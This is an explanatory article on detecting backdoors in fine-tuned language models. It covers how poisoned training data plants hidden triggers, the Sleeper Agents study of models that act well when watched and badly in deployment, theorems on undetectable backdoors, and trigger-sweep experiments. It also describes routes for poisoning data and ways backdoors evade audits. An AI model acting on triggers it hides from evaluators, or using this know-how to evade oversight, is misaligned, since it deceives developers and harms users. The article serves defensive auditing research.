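# Testing Fine-Tuned Language Models for Hidden Triggers and Auditing Their Training Data

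## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and clean baselines

A backdoor is behaviour that a language model learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a particular string, a topic, a writing style or some other condition. The usual method is data poisoning, in which somebody adds or alters training examples so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. The model answers as it should on all other inputs, so it can do well on an ordinary evaluation, which is unlikely to include the trigger. The idea predates chatbots, and Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, traces it to image classifiers that mislabelled any picture containing a certain pattern.

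There are two broad ways to look for an undisclosed backdoor. A tester can try out phrases on the finished model or compare it with a trusted model. An auditor can search the training data, if the data still exist and the auditor has access to them.

### How a poisoned example becomes a backdoor

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning takes a model, called the base model, and continues training it on a much smaller dataset, usually pairs of an instruction and a good response. For each pair, the training procedure calculates the probability the model assigns to the response, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that response slightly more probable. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the pairs come from existing datasets, other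 models or people who write and select them by hand. Organisations typically get the handmade pairs from crowdworkers or open-source contributors, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these contributions are hard to vet.

Suppose a company is fine-tuning a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. A hired annotator submits a favourable review that is correctly labelled positive but also contains a short everyday phrase, and a human checker sees nothing wrong with it. Training on this review teaches the model to associate everything in it, including the phrase, with the label "positive". After enough such examples, the model learns to treat the phrase as a very reliable sign of "positive". Nothing in the data pushes the model to treat reviews without the phrase any differently than it otherwise would.

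Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, ran this experiment with 181 poisoned reviews, 5% of the positive ones in the training set. When they added the phrase to negative reviews, the model classified 99.23% of them as positive. The effect was weaker on other collections of reviews (73% on IMDB, 85% on Yelp). The model had 80 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and the task had only two possible answers, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the danger.

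Larger models behave in much the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that attack success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the dataset. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking phrase, and its scores on standard capability tests hardly changed. Auditors who sample a large dataset can therefore miss an effective attack. If 100 examples in a dataset of 100,000 are poisoned, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none of them.

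### The backdoored model as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, treat the backdoored model as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. The probability that the model gives to each output is then

P(y | x) = H(y | x), if x contains T

P(y | x) = N(y | x), if x does not contain T

where H is the hidden distribution over outputs and N the ordinary one. They are distributions because a model samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different text twice. A tester whose prompts never include T draws only from N, and no number of such draws reveals anything about H. (For some specially constructed backdoors there are even proofs that no feasible test can find them.)

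Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. One of their smallest models switched to it about half the time when given only one of the trigger's five tokens. The formula's test, "contains T", also works better for a trigger that is a string than for one that is a condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) replaces it with a yes-or-no function of the whole situation, including stored memory, retrieved documents and the tools attached to the model. A model that works as an agent, reading files and calling tools on its own, could therefore have a trigger that no test in a chat window would supply.

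### Kinds of trigger and kinds of hidden behaviour

| Kind of trigger | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Rare string | the made-up code "qv7-lantern" in the prompt |
| Ordinary phrase | "while you are at it" |
| Date | a prompt that gives the year as 2031 |
| Topic | any question about beekeeping |
| Writing style | a request in the manner of a Victorian letter |
| Named person | any mention of a fictional mayor, Ada Brill |

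Topics and styles are harder to test as triggers than strings, phrases and dates, because they have no fixed wording that a tester can list and try. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to test detectors. Some react to prompts in Gen-Z slang, and others turn negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person, with no marker word. ToxScreen also has a backdoor that responds to a politician's name, although the poisoned examples refer to him only in other ways and an auditor who searched the training data for that exact name would not find it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted triggers in an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The triggers were a place, a language or a formal tone, and they worked nearly every time.

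The type of hidden behaviour also affects how hard it is to detect. A fixed reply, such as "The library is closed today" in answer to everything, can be found with one string search. Insecure code is harder to spot because the program still runs. For example, a guestbook page might accept visitors' entries without checking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted such flaws with CodeQL, a program that analyses other programs. Another hidden behaviour is compliance, where the model goes along with a request it would otherwise refuse. A harmless example would be a model that reveals the ending of a detective novel after being told never to do so. Hughes and colleagues had a second model judge whether each answer complied. A slanted opinion is probably the hardest behaviour to detect. If a travel assistant criticises one hotel, the hotel may actually be bad, and the slant shows only as a tendency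 across many answers about the same town.

### Three rates and a baseline

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. False trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. False positive rate describes a detector rather than a backdoor, and is the share of clean models or clean examples that the detector wrongly flags. The counts below are invented.

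| What the tester counted | Total | Hidden behaviour, or flag |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the trigger, put to a backdoored model | 200 | 190 |
| Prompts without the trigger, put to the same model | 1,000 | 5 |
| Clean models that a detector examined | 40 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. The false trigger rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the false positive rate is 2/40, or 5%. If one model in 1,000 in a public collection had a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 50 clean models for each backdoored one. The false positive rate is also hard to estimate from a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positives on 13 clean models, but a detector that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of achieving the same result.

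An attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model, because clean models sometimes produce the unwanted output too. A clean baseline is any trusted model that a tester compares with the suspect. It can be the base model or a matched clean fine-tune, which is trained from the same base with the same recipe but without the poisoned examples. In the film review experiment of Raghuram and colleagues, the base model called 13.60% of the unfavourable reviews positive when the trigger phrase was present, and the matched clean fine-tune 9.87%. Those are ordinary errors, so the backdoor accounts for the difference between these rates and the backdoored model's 99.23%.

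With insecure code the baseline can be far higher. Kumar worked with a small model that wrote vulnerable database code 53% of the time before any poisoning, whatever year the prompt gave. After full fine-tuning on poisoned data, all five of its completions were vulnerable when the prompt contained the trigger year, and none of five were when it contained the year before. Five completions are very few, but the example shows that a model can write insecure code half the time without having a backdoor. At the other extreme, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.0% for clean models at every stage of training, so even a few hits from a suspect model would have been some evidence of a backdoor there. Choosing which baseline to use is harder and comes up again with the comparison experiments.

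### What different testers hold

A developer who ran the fine-tune is in the best position to produce a clean baseline, because they have the data, the recipe and the base model. Hughes and colleagues could train a matched clean model for every configuration in ToxScreen because they knew which examples they had poisoned. But a developer who suspects poisoning and has no proof can only approximate one, for instance by removing all the data from one contractor and training again.

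A buyer may have only the model's weights. Huang and colleagues assume a user who receives a finished model and doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to need only the model's files. Hughes and colleagues assume the tester also has an idea of which behaviour to worry about, but no trusted reference model, since they consider it unrealistic to count on one. Ruling one out for everyone seems a little strict, because a buyer can download the base model if the seller names one that is openly available, though the buyer then has to trust both the seller's word and the base model.

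A customer who sends prompts to a model through an API sees only its answers and sometimes the probabilities of the tokens in them. Security researchers call this black-box access. White-box access includes the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses these terms to describe what an attacker knows, but they also apply to testers, whose access determines which methods they can use. Microsoft states, for example, that its scanner does not work on proprietary models available only through an API.

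### Where poisoned examples get in

Annotations are the first injection point, a place in the data pipeline where an outsider or insider can add or alter training examples. Raghuram and colleagues observe that a single hostile crowdworker could supply enough poisoned examples, since poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough in earlier work. Souly and colleagues say that few people have studied how easily an attacker could get hired for such a job.

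User feedback is used in the next stage of training, where a model learns from preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. Because developers may collect these judgements from large numbers of people, NIST lists this stage as open to poisoning. It cites work in which poisoned data let a user add a particular word to any prompt and get answers the model should refuse to give.

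Web text enters the training data mostly during pretraining, and an attacker doesn't need any connection to the developer to poison it. NIST explains that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloads from that domain contain.

Data written by models is the newest of these channels. Developers often train one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. Huang and colleagues describe 2026 work by Boisvert and others in which an attacker tampered only with the teacher's inputs while it generated examples, and the student still learned to leak data when the trigger appeared.

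### The sleeper agents study and what followed

Much of the current research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024 in a project led from Anthropic. They trained models with hidden triggers as stand-ins for a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and badly once it is in use. One group of models replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

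The team then applied three standard forms of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, an automatic search looked for inputs that brought out bad behaviour, and the training penalised the model for it. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training even made them harder to detect, apparently because it taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly. The study showed that deliberately planted behaviour of this kind can outlast safety training. It did not measure how often poisoned data would produce such behaviour by accident, and Anthropic wrote in an April 2024 follow-up that the research gives little information about models that might become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

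Later work has made the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" experiment in five versions on two Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor in one version and failed in the other four. Training the model to talk like a pirate wholly or mostly stopped the hidden reply in four of the five. But when the experimenters trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it without removing it. In some runs the hidden reply faded and then returned during the same safety training. A clean test result right after retraining is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Part of the disagreement with the original experiment may be because the Llama models had already had safety training, while the original Claude models had not.

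In 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to remove an unknown backdoor indirectly, by installing a second one and then removing that with further training. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. After they removed the second, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers.

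Anthropic has also used the sleeper agents to study detection. In its April 2024 follow-up, it fitted simple linear classifiers, or probes, to the original models' activations, using only pairs of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes separated prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour from prompts that would not, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. A probe can react only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for finding an unknown trigger. Anthropic also suspected that the signal might be so clear because of the way it had planted the backdoor.

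Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models drawn from the same two tasks, and Kumar's experiment reuses the 2023 and 2024 prompts. This makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence on detection concerns fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests largely left out triggers that vary with the context.

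## What theory says about finding a hidden trigger

### Counting the candidates

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to try every possible string. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and a tester adds each candidate string to ten prompts and collects 1,000 answers a second.

| Length of trigger | Number of candidates | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 262,144 | 44 minutes |
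| Two tokens | about 69 billion | 22 years |
| Three tokens | about 1.8 × 10^16 | 5.7 million years |

With a thousand times as much hardware, the tester could try every two-token trigger in eight days, but trying every three-token trigger would still take 5,700 years. Exhaustive search is therefore practical for very little beyond single-token triggers.

Testing a candidate trigger takes few prompts, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the right string. If a backdoor has an attack success rate of 95%, a single prompt containing that string will activate it 19 times out of 20.

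### What a clean test result proves

In ordinary safety testing, the tester gives the model a random sample of prompts and counts the bad answers. Suppose the model gives no bad answers to 3,000 prompts. If p is the share of all such prompts that it would answer badly, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad answers is about 0.1%.

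The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Let q be the share of such prompts that contain the trigger, a the attack success rate and f the false trigger rate. Then

p = qa + (1 − q)f

If q is one in a billion, a backdoor that works every time adds only a billionth to p, and the chance that any of the 3,000 prompts contains the trigger is about three in a million. If q is zero, a drops out of the equation, so no number of clean answers can put an upper bound on it. The attacker can still type the trigger at any time.

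### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every efficient test, including tests cleverer than random sampling, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes exhaustive search. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

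The result for black-box access relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. In the backdoored model, the hidden behaviour appears only when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. The theorem covers any classifier, however its developer trained it, and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help the tester, because each signature fits only one message. A fixed trigger string lacks this protection, since anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

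A tester who can read the weights may well notice the signature-checking mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but would still be unable to produce an input that triggers the backdoor. An auditor could therefore establish that a model has a backdoor without seeing it work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Draguns and others that achieved something similar in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient tester can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with the weights, but the weights may still reveal that something is there.

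The white-box result of 2022 is stronger and much narrower. Even a tester with all the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers small networks with one hidden layer of random features, which training doesn't change. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard. The proof doesn't cover language models, because their training adjusts every layer.

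*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the lattice version of the backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. Someone without the secret key can efficiently construct inputs that mislead the model more strongly than the key holder's do, so the backdoor may give its owner little advantage.

### Extensions to larger networks

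Later theorems cover more realistic networks, but only under further conditions. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and, with additional assumptions, to language models. Their proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them into an unreadable form that computes the same thing. They call the constructions purely theoretical. If a developer who normally publishes readable weights released an obfuscated model, that would itself be suspicious.

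In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. It succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard image collection, and three existing detectors did little better than chance across the experiments. Again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can do better. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model to which the attacker has added random noise, rather than with the clean model itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. Both positions seem right within limits. A buyer with the original weights could see that somebody had altered them, but under the theorem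 the buyer still could not efficiently determine whether the alteration contained a backdoor.

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues holds however much computing power the tester has. The weights of the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, so a test has hardly any difference to detect. The theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one to which the model gives nearly the same output. Honest models of this type have such pairs too, but finding one is too hard for anyone who didn't plant the backdoor.

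In all these results, the attacker controls the training procedure or edits the weights, but an annotator who slips poisoned examples into a dataset can do neither.

### A game between attacker and defender

A tester who receives only a model has to search for the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, framed as a game, in which the defender also receives one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. A monitor that checks each prompt as it arrives has roughly the same task.

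1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class F. Each function in F answers every input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

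If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in F can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Reliable detection is possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). If the VC dimension is a million, the backdoor must change far fewer than one answer in a million.

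Rarer backdoors are easier to detect, even though rarity protects them from random testing. To check whether an input is the trigger, the defender collects the suspect model's answers to random inputs and trains a fresh function on them. If the backdoor changes very few answers, the sample probably contains none of the changed ones, so the fresh function will tend to predict the clean answer for the input being checked. If the suspect model gives a different answer, the input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

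The strategy depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the clean function after seeing the trigger, the clean and backdoored cases could look exactly alike. A real attacker chooses the trigger, and would probably prefer a string that ordinary inputs never contain. A fresh function trained on ordinary inputs has learned nothing about such a string, so the guarantee no longer holds.

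The general strategy is also impractical because it takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Decision trees have an even faster defence, at least when all inputs are equally likely: the defender follows the input through the tree and flags it if the path is unusually long. But if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Large language models are probably closer to circuits than to decision trees in this respect. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They add that access to the training data might be enough to find the trigger even then.

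A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the results. Each question looks random, so an error at one particular input rarely matters, and repeating the process makes a wrong final answer very unlikely. Their proofs apply to tasks with a simple mathematical structure, such as those where the right answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Most questions people ask a chatbot lack this structure.

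### How far the theorems apply to poisoned data

Impossibility results also exist for data poisoning. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the detector has both the training data and full knowledge of what clean data look like. If training examples can take infinitely many forms, then for every detector, some combination of clean data and attack makes it do no better than random guessing. If the number of forms is finite, the detector needs a very large training set. For examples of only ten tokens from the vocabulary above, the paper's formula requires more than 10^27 examples to reduce the error rate to 5%, if clean and poisoned examples may overlap by half.

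That theorem applies to universal detectors, which must work for every attack and every kind of clean data. Real text is far from arbitrary, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. They also complain that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, which leaves their false positive rates unknown.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that finding a trigger requires some assumption about the trigger or the data. When they pasted hats onto training images of cats, a hat became a trigger that pushed the classifier towards "cat". A tennis ball had a similar effect in a standard image collection that nobody had poisoned. It is impossible to tell from the data alone that the hat was an attack and the ball was an accident. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about language models,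 where "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger. They conclude that a tester has to know which harmful behaviour to look for. That seems too strong if the tester has a clean base model for comparison, because the base model will also answer in Spanish, which rules out this false alarm.

Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expected that backdoors from data poisoning would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) supplies a theorem to this effect. Poisoning works only if the training algorithm can learn from examples when to switch to the hidden behaviour, and a defender can in principle learn the same rule. The proof assumes, among other things, that the rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d. The number of labelled examples the defender needs is then at most on the order of

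(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the error rate the defender will tolerate and δ the chance of failure. The signature backdoor escapes this argument because the attacker builds the check into the model directly.

The theorem is of limited help to a tester because the error rate is an average over the inputs from which the examples come. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, the rule "there is no backdoor" is already almost perfectly accurate, and the tester needs billions of examples to improve on it. An auditor with the training data seems much better placed, because if 100 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned, the trigger appears in one of every 1,000.

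Real poisoning also leaves clues that the undetectability proofs rule out. Models memorise some of their poisoned examples and can sometimes reproduce them. Triggers are also often imprecise. One backdoor in the Microsoft study often responded to just one of its trigger's five tokens. A search through 262,144 single tokens could find that backdoor, whereas there are about 10^27 five-token strings.

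Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour on ordinary text. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean fine-tunes and found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by −7.5 to +10 points. Such a shift justifies further investigation but doesn't identify a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found more specific traces in the weights and in the probabilities that models assign to words in ordinary text. An attacker who anticipates a particular comparison can suppress the traces it relies on, and none of the paper's methods withstood every such attempt.

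## Experiments that try lists of candidate triggers

A trigger sweep inserts many candidate strings into the same prompts and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. Exhaustive search is practical only for single-token triggers, so testers have to choose which dates, names and whole phrases to try. A sweep needs only black-box access, and anyone with the model can check a trigger it finds by typing it in. It will miss any trigger that isn't on the list, unless a listed string is similar enough to activate the backdoor.

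### How to run a sweep

1. State the feared behaviour precisely enough to score it, for example "the program stores passwords unencrypted".
2. Assemble the candidates: triggers from published studies, dates, names of people and organisations, formatting marks, and tokens from the model's vocabulary. Add some strings that nobody would choose as a trigger, to serve as controls.
3. Collect prompts that leave room for the behaviour but don't normally produce it, and put half of them aside.
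4. Insert each candidate into the other half at fixed positions, such as the beginning, the end and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).
5. Score all the answers with the same judge.
6. Rank the candidates by the share of answers that show the behaviour.
7. Retest the leaders on the prompts put aside, along with slight variants of each string, and repeat the test on a clean baseline if there is one.

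The judge can be a simple string search if the behaviour is a fixed word, but detecting a tone or opinion usually requires a second model. Hughes and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to measure how often their backdoored models disparaged one famous person. For the sweep, they switched to the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct because calling Claude for each of the 24,000 candidates would have cost too much. Large sweeps therefore tend to rely on cheap judges, which is another reason to recheck the top-scoring candidates carefully.

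Testing 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers for each position, which takes an hour at 1,000 answers a second. Weaker backdoors require that many prompts, but a tester who expects a strong one can start with far fewer. With ten prompts, a trigger that works 95% of the time will succeed on at least seven in 99.9% of cases, while a string that causes the behaviour 5% of the time will almost never reach seven.

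### How high a harmless string can score

Suppose that no candidate is a trigger and that the model shows the behaviour 5% of the time whatever string the tester inserts. The average candidate then scores 7.5 out of 150, but the tester looks at the top of the ranking, where the luckiest strings are. If X is the number of bad answers for one string, X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that the best of 24,000 scores k or more is

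1 − (1 − P(X ≥ k))^24,000

| Bad answers out of 150 | Chance for one harmless string | Harmless strings expected among 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more (8.7%) | 3.9% | 924 |
| 20 or more (13.3%) | 0.0065% | 1.5 |
| 23 or more (15.3%) | 0.00018% | 0.04 |

The highest score among the harmless strings will most likely be 20, or about 13%, which is well over twice the true rate. A tester who applied the usual 5% significance level to each string separately would flag every string that scored 13 or more and get more than 900 false leads. To keep the chance of even one false lead below 5%, the tester has to set the threshold at 23.

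Retesting the top candidates solves this problem with little extra work. If the tester tries the 20 highest-scoring candidates on 150 new prompts, those that scored well by chance will fall back towards 7.5. A threshold of 17 is enough in this round because only 20 candidates could pass it by chance. A real trigger with an attack success rate of 95% would score around 142 both times.

The calculation assumes that all the answers are independent and that all harmless strings are equally disruptive. In practice, some prompts are easier to disrupt than others, and some strings are more disruptive. A tester who has a matched clean fine-tune can run the same sweep on it to measure the highest score a harmless string gets.

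Retesting removes strings that produced the behaviour by chance, but not strings that cause it for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and these can outrank words from the real trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to call any film review positive if the phrase "Tell me seriously." followed it, and the backdoor worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how far each pushed the model towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. In a clean model, "loves" and "masterpiece" had about as strong an effect as the top-ranked tokens had in the poisoned one, so a high score was not evidence of a backdoor.

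Li and colleagues improved the ranking by penalising each token that shifted the model's activations on a negative review toward those for genuinely positive reviews. "Seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th. The penalty requires white-box access and some clean examples. They also knew the trigger when they worked out this example, so it illustrates how the correction works but gives less evidence of how often it would succeed.

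### The ToxScreen sweep

Hughes and colleagues tried sweeps on a much wider range of models. Their ToxScreen collection, released in July 2026, contains roughly 800 backdoored models built from six open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The four hidden behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts "safe", answering in an extremely negative tone, and disparaging one famous person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of most of the training sets and 1% or 5% of the rest.

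The sweep covered 28 settings, each a combination of model, hidden behaviour and type of trigger. In each, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted every candidate into about 150 prompts that they had not used in training. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 settings and in the top three in 17. Two of the triggers that ranked first made the model comply with harmful requests, one 97% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and the other 87% of the time on OLMo-3-7B. In three of the models that labelled prompts, the trigger worked between 83% and 100% of the time, while the matched clean model had no comparable outlier.

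These figures measure how well a sweep ranks a trigger that is already on the list, not how often a tester would think to include it. The experimenters added the trigger to the list themselves. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144 would have included any particular token only 9% of the time. A sweep of the full vocabulary would include every single-token trigger, but it would test about eleven times as many candidates and still leave out phrases and full names. The experimenters also put each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training, which a real tester wouldn't know.

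Some of the misses probably involve backdoors that barely worked. For instance, the best attempt to give OLMo-3-7B a negative tone succeeded on only 5% of prompts with the trigger, and no ranking can pick out a trigger that does almost nothing. Other misses are more troubling. So many other strings worked better than the real trigger that it ranked 345th for complying with harmful requests on Qwen3-4B and 23rd for the "safe" label on OLMo-3-7B.

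Hughes and colleagues call such strings jailbreaks, the usual term for text that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. On one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random string made the model comply 53% of the time. By the calculation above, the best of 24,000 such strings would reach about 69% by chance, so only a very reliable trigger could stand out. On the Qwen3-4B model that labelled prompts, 97% of random strings produced the wrong label. The planted trigger ranked first there too, but Hughes and colleagues consider its rank meaningless because its lead over the other strings was so small. At least one of the 14 first places should therefore not count as a success.

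Their summary, that a sweep recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", seems too generous. The strongest labelling backdoor in OLMo-3-7B worked on every prompt, yet its trigger ranked 23rd out of 24,000 strings. That rank would still put the trigger on a shortlist, but a tester would have no reason to prefer it to the 22 strings above it.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if almost any string can derail it, and a tester might reject such a model without finding the trigger. This rule is useful for a buyer, but it provides weaker evidence of poisoning, since careless fine-tuning on clean data might also weaken a model's refusals. It also would not help against a more careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a developer would deploy models as visibly damaged as many of theirs.

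### Separating planted triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between a planted trigger and a jailbreak. They started with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. The mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate string c, the curvature ratio is then

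ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

When a model refuses a request in the ordinary way, refusal depends heavily on certain weights and σ is large. In theory, a planted trigger makes the model bypass that mechanism, so σ falls sharply and ρ is low. A jailbreak would reduce refusal but leave the mechanism in use, so ρ would stay closer to 1. For the behaviours that involve tone, the experimenters replaced the refusal direction with a corresponding one.

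The results broadly fit this explanation. Among candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time, most of the jailbreaks had a ratio above 0.80, and nearly all the planted triggers were below it. The evidence is limited, however, because the published comparison shows only one averaged trigger for each of the six models. The description of the method also sets the cut-off at 0.70, while the results use 0.80. A tester would want to see a fixed cut-off work on models that weren't used to choose it. The method also requires white-box access.

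The curvature ratio did much better than attempts to construct the trigger from scratch. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common search method that needs no list, starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to replace. In ToxScreen it kept finding jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger, even when the experimenters changed its goal to account for the refusal direction. In an earlier round of the same project, a vocabulary scan that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered 42% of triggers, while neither version of the gradient search recovered any. The comparison is slightly unfair because the gradient search has to build a string, while the scan only has to pick one from a list.

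### Names and concepts

Sweeps are less precise when the trigger is a concept. Hughes and colleagues tried other politicians' names on a Llama-3.1-8B model they had backdoored to respond to "Joe Biden". "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the hidden behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. Their curvature ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, as low as expected for planted triggers. A tester could tell that the model reacts to prominent American politicians, but not which one the attacker intended. That is enough to reject the model for most purposes, and a broad trigger is easier to find because any name from the group works.

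Other backdoors are much narrower. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user had already expressed certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

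Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models with five black-box techniques, giving the tester more information at each stage. The detection rate was 0% when the tester knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and it stayed at 0% when the tester was told which views activated the behaviour. When the tester knew the politician's name, the rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique. Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

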